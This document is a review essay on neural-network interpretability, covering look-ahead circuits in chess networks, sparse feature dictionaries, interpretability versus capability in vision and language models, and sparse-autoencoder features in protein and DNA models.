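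The team used puzzles that Leela solves but that are difficult for a weaker network. They altered each board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela chose a different move. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time, and measured how far the correct move's log-odds fell. If the move's probability drops from 80% to 50%, for example, its odds drop from 4 to 1 and its log-odds by about 1.4. Patching the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect, especially the square for the player's second move, which is the third move of the sequence.

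Some attention heads carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, and cutting that single connection also made the network less likely to choose the correct move. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. Together with the interventions, this is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than a probe alone. But the team selected puzzles that favour look-ahead, so we can't infer from these results how often the network relies on it in ordinary play.

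*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer sequences. It used the same set of about 22,000 puzzles for sequences of up to five moves and another 2,200 for sequences of seven. The count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probes predicted the seventh move's square only weakly, though better than from a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of what the network can do without search.

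Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. He labelled each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece, and the player's next move lands elsewhere. One head in layer 12 matters greatly in 112 puzzles and much less in other types. In "123" puzzles, where all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. Probes can read the squares of the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching a square that only the opponent's move uses has little direct effect.

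Cruz studied another 609 puzzles that had an alternative good line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it processes more than one continuation. A full account of look-ahead would therefore need to cover several mechanisms and when each one operates. The location of a mechanism may also vary with the input, even when the weights stay the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies an eight-layer network that takes a skill rating as an input. As the rating goes up, the heads with the most influence on knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, tend to lie in deeper layers.

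### Right answers that the network discards

Knowing that a network contains a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network that Jenner's team had used. To get a move from every layer, they adapted the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations straight into the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. Play based on the input encoding alone has an Elo rating of about 350, play from layer 10 about 1,080, and the full network about 2,270.

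Although the moves generally improve from layer to layer, the network often finds the solution to a puzzle in an intermediate layer and then outputs a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same selection criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87%, and the network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68%.

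The network still seems to look ahead in these positions. The team repeated Jenner's three analyses and found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The network's separate estimate of who is winning also favours the position after the correct move in 97% of cases. The team therefore looked for a competing influence and found that later layers give more weight to cautious considerations such as king safety. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

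This is good evidence that caution causes many of the errors, though it leaves more than a quarter of them unexplained. The look-ahead mechanism works as Jenner describes in these positions, but someone relying on that account alone would predict the wrong move. Any explanation built from a single circuit has this gap, because predicting the output also requires knowing what else influences it and how strongly.

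### Replacing the network's parts with readable ones

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the whole of BT4, a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without search. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and an MLP, which processes each square separately using neurons like those in the small network described earlier. The team trained a sparse substitute for each of these 30 modules. They believe they are the first to do this for both kinds of module in a transformer.

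The substitute for an MLP is called a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a module's input and predicts its output:

z = Top-K(W₁x + b₁)  ŷ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the module's input for one square, z is a list of 16,384 feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted output. Top-K sets all but the K largest activations to zero. The team used K = 30, so at most 30 features account for what the module does at any square. The substitute for attention, called Lorsa, also has 16,384 features with 30 active per square, and it records which other squares contributed to each feature. Together, the substitutes contain nearly half a million features.

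Three chess players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, scored how consistent each feature's activations looked on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which source the feature came from. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. The Lorsa score may be an underestimate, because the team hid the information about contributing squares to keep the comparison blind. The choice of unit therefore matters a great deal, and judging BT4 by its neurons would make it seem far less interpretable than it is.

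Consistency ratings leave open whether a person's description of a feature is correct. Chess makes this easy to check, because a description such as "the opponent's knight" can be turned into a rule that a program applies to every square. Precision is the share of the squares where the feature is active that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. These are six of the roughly twenty features for which Lin and colleagues report both figures:

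| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that one of the player's pawns can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The square the network's preferred move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
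| The square the network's preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The first description is as good as a description can be. The last is nearly always true when the feature is active, but the feature is active on only 170 of every 10,000 squares that fit the description, and something unknown distinguishes those 170 from the rest. Lin and colleagues suspect that the description is too broad rather than wrong because of feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one human concept into many narrower features.

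But a broad description with low recall can be true of a feature without predicting when it will be active. For example, a feature active only on the squares diagonally next to the king would fit the rule "same colour as the king's square" with 100% precision, because those squares always have that colour. A king away from the edge has four such neighbours out of 32 squares of that colour, so recall would be 12.5%. The figures of 100% and 8.6% in the table can't rule out a narrower meaning of this kind.

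The team then used the features to explain individual moves. In one position, White can checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gives the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced part of the calculation and found three attention features that carry the information that White's bishop controls h7. Blocking that information lowered the mate's probability to 23.4%, and subtracting the three features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%. The larger drop is less convincing, because double subtraction may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

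Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook protected that square, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%. They also traced the error to one of White's own pawns, which has no role in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability to 91.7%, and deleting the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence, which fits well with what Sandmann and colleagues found in a different version of Leela.

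This explanation of a mistake is detailed, and much of it rests on causal interventions, but it covers only one position. For each candidate move, the method builds a graph of the features that matter most. The graphs for different moves have little in common, so understanding one helps little with the next. The top 100 features for a position's two most likely moves overlapped by 7% on average, equivalent to sharing about 13 of them.

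The substitutes are also approximate. They capture more than 60% of the variance in each module's output, but errors in 30 modules may add up. Some features have no known interpretation. Lin and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the substitutes introduce errors, that the features don't fit the assumed form, that people are limited in what they can recognise on a board, and that part of the network really is opaque. We can't determine from their data which of these is responsible.

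*Chessformer* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common interpretable features are in another model, Maia-3. The researchers trained a single transcoder with 8,192 features across the model's layers and annotated the first 20 features from each layer. Most of these appeared interpretable. Because the order of features is arbitrary, the sample is close to random, which makes it better evidence than a hand-picked list, but the same people proposed the features' meanings and judged them. Human concepts are also less surprising in Maia models than in AlphaZero or Leela, because Maia models are built to imitate human players.

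### Knowing everything a Go program knows

Closer study did uncover more, as the 2021 paper predicted, but any new finding would have confirmed that prediction. A much harder challenge, posted on the Alignment Forum, is to know everything about Go that the best Go program has learned. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to a new strategy, such as an opponent copying its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights.

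People who replied to the challenge doubted that this was a well-defined goal. A program might contain more memorised rules than anyone could read. Two programs trained in the same way from different random starting weights will choose different moves in many positions, so exact imitation might require copying arbitrary details. And nobody could hold all of the program's knowledge in mind. One person suggested a more manageable version, in which a system answers any question about what the program knows, or a professional player learns its principles in a year of training. The challenge's author would accept an inexact description as long as it captured the relevant details, and would let people use a computer to work out its consequences.

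No study of a strong chess or Go network has met even this weaker standard. The grandmasters learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas, but not how to predict its play. Lin and colleagues can explain a move in great detail once the network has produced it. The ring attack on KataGo is perhaps the clearest sign of how much researchers still don't understand. They discovered it by training another program to beat KataGo, and only afterwards looked inside KataGo for the cause. Someone who understood what KataGo had learned about Go would already have known that it misjudges rings. For now, researchers who want a complete explanation have to work with networks far smaller than any that plays chess or Go well.

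## Image and video-game networks: when features become understandable

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reported Olah's conjecture that, beyond the very simplest models, networks become easier to interpret as they become more capable, up to about human ability. Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the internals of image classifiers, confirmed in a comment that the post described his views accurately.

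Olah drew the conjecture as a curve, with capability on the horizontal axis and ease of interpretation on the vertical. It starts high, because a simple linear regression has only a few coefficients to read. It falls as models grow more complicated, because they can't yet express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Stronger networks can express the full concepts, so the curve rises again until about human performance. Beyond that point, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

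A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would fall on the curve. Olah expected it to have abstractions that Go players lack but could understand with effort, though he called this "wild speculation". Something similar happened when grandmasters studied AlphaZero's chess concepts.

If the curve is correct, networks should have more understandable features as their ability rises toward human level, and fewer as it rises beyond that. A test that mixes networks from below and above human level could find no trend, because the rise and the fall might cancel out.

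Olah's main evidence was that the image classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought this evidence was weak. Nobody knew in detail how these classifiers constructed their apparent concepts, and the images that activate a neuron most strongly can be unrecognisable. He also noted that a network could use simple concepts that are hard to find, just as people's concepts are hard for neuroscientists to recover from the brain's wiring.

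### Matching units to labelled images

Any test of the curve needs a way to measure how understandable a network is. Bau, Zhou and colleagues had already proposed one in *Network Dissection* (2017) for convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. Each layer contains many units. A unit checks every position in the image for the same pattern and produces a map of where it detects that pattern.

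The team assembled a library of images, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the team found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They highlighted the parts of every image where the unit reached that level, then compared those regions with the labelled regions for each concept:

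score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

with both counts added up over all the relevant images. Suppose a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 300 pixels belong to both. The score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. The team called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors, but the ranking of networks stayed stable.

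To check the labels, people looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and judged whether a label described them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden had too few words for simple shapes and textures.

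A layer's final result is the number of different concepts its units detect. This measure can't test the second half of Olah's curve, because a unit that responds to something outside Broden gets a low score whether that thing is alien to people or a familiar concept that Broden omits.

### The rotation experiment

Bau's team then asked whether there was anything special about individual units. Earlier research had suggested that a random mixture of units was just as meaningful as a single one. Imagine one unit whose activation a indicates lamps and another whose activation b indicates beds. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives new units with the values

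(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Neither new number has a clear meaning, because each depends on both lamps and beds. But the rotation loses no information, since a later layer can recover a and b from them.

The experiment did this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognises places. If h is the layer's activation vector, Q a random rotation and g the rest of the network, then

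g(h) = g(Qᵀ(Qh))

where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. A network that stores Qh and applies Qᵀ before continuing gives exactly the same answers as the original. Its accuracy is therefore identical, but it had 80% fewer concepts with a detector. Partial rotations removed fewer.

Two networks can therefore behave identically while one has five times as many understandable units as the other. Bau and colleagues concluded that good performance doesn't guarantee or require interpretability. The result also shows that, in this layer, not every mixture of units is as meaningful as the individual units.

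The rotated network still contains the lamp and bed concepts, but along directions that no longer line up with its units. Researchers could undo the rotation if they knew Q, or search for the directions with a sparse autoencoder if they didn't. The experiment shows that counting readable units can badly underestimate how much people could understand. It also compares a trained network with one the team constructed, so interpretability and performance might still go together in networks produced by ordinary training.

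Among the trained networks that Bau's team tested, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks with more object detectors also tended to be more accurate on a new task, recognising human actions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, likewise links interpretability to how well a network's features transfer to new tasks.

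In other comparisons, the number of detectors changed without a matching change in accuracy. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each layer's activations to speed up training, left AlexNet's accuracy at about 50% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. The team suspected that batch normalisation lets training rotate the layer's axes freely. Widening the last layer from 256 to 768 units added many detectors, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening it further, to 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

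The training task also affected which concepts a network's units detected. Networks that learned from unlabelled images, for example by putting scrambled pieces back in order, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour. Bau's team suggested that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires.

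### Varied training in a video game

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues proposed a different condition for features to be understandable. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random. The network uses a single small image of the screen to choose an action and estimate its chance of success.

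To find features, the team calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to that estimate. They then grouped the contributions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which McGrath's team later used on AlphaZero. The resulting features corresponded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving in a particular direction.

By editing the weights, the team confirmed that the network used these features. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with almost no change in other failures. Making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised the share to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the team hadn't found.

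Only one of the network's five convolutional layers had features that were easy to interpret. That layer located objects, whose arrangement the game randomised. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the layers that seemed to deal with these were much harder to interpret. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops understandable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

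"Understanding RL Vision" proposes that a network trained on data with little variety can memorise it and so has no need to learn general features, the only kind the paper expects to be understandable. An agent trained on just 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

To test the hypothesis, the team trained 14 networks, two for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two researchers scored eight features from each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether it affected the estimate of success in a sensible way. They did not know how many levels each network had trained on. The table gives averages over the two networks for each number of levels, with scores also averaged over both researchers.

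| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so success in training doesn't indicate whether the features are understandable. Success on new levels is a better but imprecise guide. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the networks got better at new levels without any increase in interpretable features. With 3,000 training levels, they completed 90% of new ones, but the researchers judged only about a third of their features interpretable.

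Hilton and colleagues still called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The scores were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of a network's estimates. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it.

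The "if" half of the hypothesis is weaker than the "only if" half. Variety can't produce an understandable feature that the task doesn't need, and the team meant this half only as a claim about what usually happens. It also failed a test. The images the team generated to activate the network's neurons were shapeless clouds of colour, and retraining the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics didn't make them clearer. The network could probably still win by recognising a few small patterns of pixels. The team concluded that the relevant kind of variety might depend on what the task demands.

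The hypothesis also does not specify whether memorised features disappear when the data become more varied. If they remain, a researcher could find many understandable features and still miss an important part of the computation.

### Testing people on nine image networks

The CoinRun scores came from two members of the research team. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) recruited more than 1,900 people online for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

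The team collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. The responses covered 767 units in nine image networks, which ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, even though the networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that making a network larger, training it on more data or improving its accuracy doesn't by itself make its units easier to understand.

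The 80% score also overstates how understandable the units are, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activity. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with images closer to the middle, and scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. People could recognise what made a unit most active without understanding what it did the rest of the time.

These results seem to contradict *Network Dissection*, in which ResNet did better than GoogLeNet, because the two studies measured different things. Bau's team counted the distinct concepts in one late layer, while Zimmermann's team measured how well people understood a typical unit from many layers. A larger network can have more understandable units in total even if the proportion stays the same. The proportion matters more to someone who wants to explain the whole network, because the larger network also has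 more units that nobody understands.

Zimmermann's test also relied on single units being the right things to study. If larger networks spread features across many units, those features could have become clearer without changing the scores.

### The best image models in 2026

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a further problem with the 2023 test. They repeated it on two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which give almost no clue to what the unit detects. Participants still did better than guessing, answering correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one of the answers.

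This flaw affects comparisons between networks. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above what people could achieve by elimination and ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above, which reverses their order. Small differences between the nine networks in the 2023 study therefore don't mean much, although the flaw has less effect on its finding that no network was dramatically clearer than the rest.

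Colin's team designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Both used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. In one task, participants studied examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

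The team compared six vision transformers. Two were trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on large general collections and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the larger classifier scored 86, CLIP and DINOv3 about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. This classifier also did better than all four foundation models on how well participants' descriptions fitted the images and how far those descriptions agreed with one another.

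People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would fit the falling part of Olah's curve. Another explanation is that training on human labels makes a classifier's features easier to understand, regardless of its ability. Comparing these two groups can't distinguish between the explanations.

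The study found no statistically significant relationship between interpretability and performance, but with only six models, it could easily have missed a moderate one. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing an image into its objects) performance were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. Colin's team's word "uncorrelated" is therefore too strong. Still, the results don't support the idea that better performance makes features clearer in models of this kind.

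How concentrated a model's features were in the image was a better predictor. Models whose features were active in a small part of the image, rather than spread across it, scored higher on the clicking task, with a correlation of 0.91. Models that grouped broad categories as people do, for example treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass, also scored higher. These correlations again rest on six models, and Zimmermann's team had found no reliable link between concentration and interpretability for single units. DINOv3 is still an encouraging case, because its training explicitly promotes local features and it is both one of the most capable models in the study and one of the clearer foundation models.

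### Size and understandable features in language models

Larger language models seem to contain more features that people can understand. *ScopeSAE* (2026) applied one sparse-autoencoder method to four models and found 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many in a model with 16 times as many weights. The two models come from different families, and the method allowed more features to be active at once in the larger one, so size may not account for the whole increase. As with *Network Dissection*, the number of interpretable features doesn't measure what proportion of the model's computation people could understand.

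Other researchers have changed the training instead of relying on larger models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models with most weights forced to be zero. Each remaining part has few connections, so its function is easier to trace. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

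Forcing more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. When Gao's team increased the model's size but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both its performance and its interpretability improved. This is the clearest case of size helping interpretability, but it depends on training that limits the model's connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models had individual explanations, which was not true of the ordinary models tested for comparison. However, according to Barez and colleagues, weight-sparse training needs much more computing power than ordinary training, and it is hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama-3.1-8B has at least a hundred times that many weights.

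In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built human concepts into a language model with 8 billion weights. Their group, Guide Labs, made a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label the training text. A layer just before the output splits each prediction exactly into contributions from these concepts, from other features the model learned without labels, and from a remainder. A researcher can strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the generated text changes.

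The team trained models of this kind across a thousandfold range of computing power. The loss in performance stayed small and did not grow with scale. The largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

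These measurements come from the developers, and they mostly test how well a model uses concepts it was trained to use. They are good evidence that people can build some understandable structure into a capable language model, but much weaker evidence for Olah's conjecture, which concerns the features a network develops without a predefined list of concepts.

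## Protein and genome models, whose subject people only partly understand

One objection to the AlphaZero study was that people invented chess and have spent centuries finding words for it. That objection applies less to proteins, which people did not invent. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. Biologists have names for many parts of proteins, but nobody thinks the list is complete.

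Protein language models, such as the widely used ESM-2, learn from amino acid sequences alone. ESM-2 is a transformer that learned by filling in hidden amino acids in natural sequences. Its training data contained no human text or labels for what proteins do, so any biological concept inside it must come from patterns in the sequences.

This makes proteins a harder test than chess, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A feature that matches no known concept may be noise, with no consistent pattern in what activates it. It may be an artefact that the sparse autoencoder created and the network doesn't use. It may be a property of proteins that the network has learned and biologists haven't discovered. Or biologists may know the property well but have left it out of the database.

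A serious worry is that some features may be artefacts of how the SAE was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features each and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. A match with a known concept is some evidence that a feature is not an artefact, since an artefact is unlikely to line up by chance with binding sites in many different proteins, but unnamed features lack this evidence.

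### Scoring features against a protein database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million weights. It has six layers, each with 320 activations per amino acid. For each layer, they trained SAEs with 10,240 features on that layer's activations from 5 million protein sequences.

They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators mark, for example, which amino acids form a binding site or belong to a domain (a section of a protein that folds and functions as a unit). The comparison covered 433 concepts and 50,000 proteins.

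Simon and Zou used precision and recall, as in the chess study, but counted amino acids instead of squares. Ordinary recall is a poor measure here because domains are long. One feature was active on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. All its activations were correct, yet its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a whole domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1. They combined the two measures into a single score:

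F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the test proteins contain four domains of 100 amino acids each. A feature is active on ten amino acids, eight of them spread across three of the domains and two outside any domain. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8. Ordinary recall is 8/400, or 0.02, which gives an F1 of about 0.04. If recall is counted by domain instead, it is 3/4, and F1 is about 0.77. Simon and Zou accepted a match if F1 was above 0.5.

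The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes a high score less informative. The recombinase feature has a perfect score even though its label, "tyrosine recombinase domain", doesn't identify which two of several hundred amino acids activate it. Some of the chess features had the same problem, but their low recall made it visible.

Simon and Zou also tried five activation thresholds for each feature, for a total of about 22 million comparisons per layer. With so many comparisons, some features would match by luck, so they required a match to hold in two separate halves of the proteins. This is a useful safeguard, though a random split can put closely related proteins in different halves.

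### More matches than single neurons

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. Part of this gap arises because the dictionary has more features than a layer has neurons, but the features also matched at a higher rate, 25% compared with 14% for neurons. The features covered 143 different concepts, and the neurons covered 15.

Simon and Zou's control experiment is more convincing than the comparison with neurons. They shuffled the values within ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the scrambled network. None of these SAEs' features matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, although hundreds picked out a single kind of amino acid. The biological features therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training, but an SAE can find amino-acid features from the input alone.

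It is less clear how surprising the matches are. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns that evolution has preserved across related proteins, rather than the physics of folding. Biologists identify many domains from the same kind of pattern, by lining up related sequences and looking for stretches that barely change, so we should expect the models and the biologists to agree to some extent. Features for disulfide bonds, which are chemical links within a protein, are better evidence, because a laboratory can detect these bonds without comparing sequences.

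### Looking into the unmatched features

Across the six layers, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20% of the features. To examine the others, Simon and Zou first looked at where they are active. Folding brings together amino acids that are far apart in the chain, so they measured distance in the folded protein. For each feature, they found its strongest activation in a protein, measured the activations within 6 ångströms (a distance of a few atoms), and compared the result with random rearrangements of the same activations. A feature that was pure noise would show no clustering, so this test can rule out noise without anyone naming the feature. The structures were predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold, so the test compares one network with another network's predictions.

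They also asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features, based on examples of proteins that activated each one to different degrees. Claude then used its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and the descriptions were nearly as accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

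This is decent evidence that many unmatched features are not noise. But Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, not where it occurred, so a description naming the right protein family could score well without identifying the relevant part of the protein. Claude also received database information about each protein, so the test favours features of proteins that people have already described.

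Some unmatched features corresponded to known concepts. One was active on the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural shape that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. In other cases, Swiss-Prot included the concept but had missed an example. One feature was active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that Swiss-Prot labels. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature had the label. The exception had a very similar sequence around the active position, and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif there. A second feature suggested that labels were missing for a domain called peptidase S1, and other databases confirmed this.

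The F1 score had counted these correct activations as errors, so some features may be better than their scores. The activations marked things that biologists already knew but Swiss-Prot had not recorded. A third feature, active in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars, may mark binding sites that no database lists. Simon and Zou acknowledge that this would need further validation.

### Reading DNA with Evo 2

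Evo 2 is trained on DNA instead of proteins. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, its training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, or letters of DNA, from every major branch of life. *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), published by the interpretability company Goodfire and co-written by Tom McGrath, notes that even experts struggle to read DNA directly. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, to train an SAE on layer 26 of the smaller model's 32 layers. They picked that layer because its features looked the most interesting to biologists, so the results may make the network as a whole seem more interpretable than it is.

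The features included ones for genes, for the boundaries between a gene's protein-coding and noncoding parts, and for common shapes in the proteins genes encode. The researchers tested one feature by introducing mutations into thousands of human coding sequences. Cells read these sequences three letters at a time, so inserting or deleting one letter changes how the rest is read. The feature was more active after such mutations than after milder ones. This is stronger evidence than a match with a database, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

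The best-known Evo 2 feature concerns prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The feature was active on known prophages in *E. coli* and on spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the letters of the spacers, so it must respond partly to the surrounding repeats rather than to the viral DNA itself. The Evo 2 team took this to mean that the network associates spacers with viruses instead of memorising viral sequences. But it could also mean that "prophage" is the wrong name and the feature represents something broader.

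Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost exactly where it should be. In others it was noisy, or active in places that had nothing to do with prophages. The researchers scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
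|---|---|
| geNomad, an established prophage detector | about 0.79 |
| A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model | 0.658 |
| The Evo 2 prophage feature | 0.636 |

The 0.636 is impressive for a feature from an SAE trained without prophage labels. But the established tool is better for finding prophages, and a name that fits the feature well in *E. coli* isn't reliable in other bacteria.

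Lindsey and colleagues also examined apparent false positives, as Simon and Zou had done with the Nudix box. They checked the genes in 305 regions that no one had labelled as prophages but that at least two of the DNA models they tested had flagged. The team classified 22 as likely prophages and 92 as possible ones. Many of the rest showed only weak signs of a virus or looked like other DNA that moves between genomes. These predictions came from whole models rather than SAE features, but they suggest caution in interpreting unexplained activations. Some do mark things that no one has labelled, but we can't estimate how many from a few well-chosen examples.

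### How many features have a name?

The share of features that researchers can name varies widely between studies, mainly because the studies set different standards. InterPLM required an F1 above 0.5 and labelled fewer than 20% of features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied SAEs to Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and found 82,525 working features. It used a much easier test, a statistically significant association with at least one entry in five databases, and 52.4% of the features passed. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features from ESMC, a newer protein model with 6 billion weights. An agent can describe anything, so the 100% figure means little until someone tests whether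 the descriptions predict new activations.

A named feature may also leave out what biologists most want to know. The Geneformer study found plenty of organised knowledge about genes but little about which genes control which others ("minimal regulatory logic" in its title). A researcher could therefore name half the features in such a model and still not find the mechanism they were looking for.

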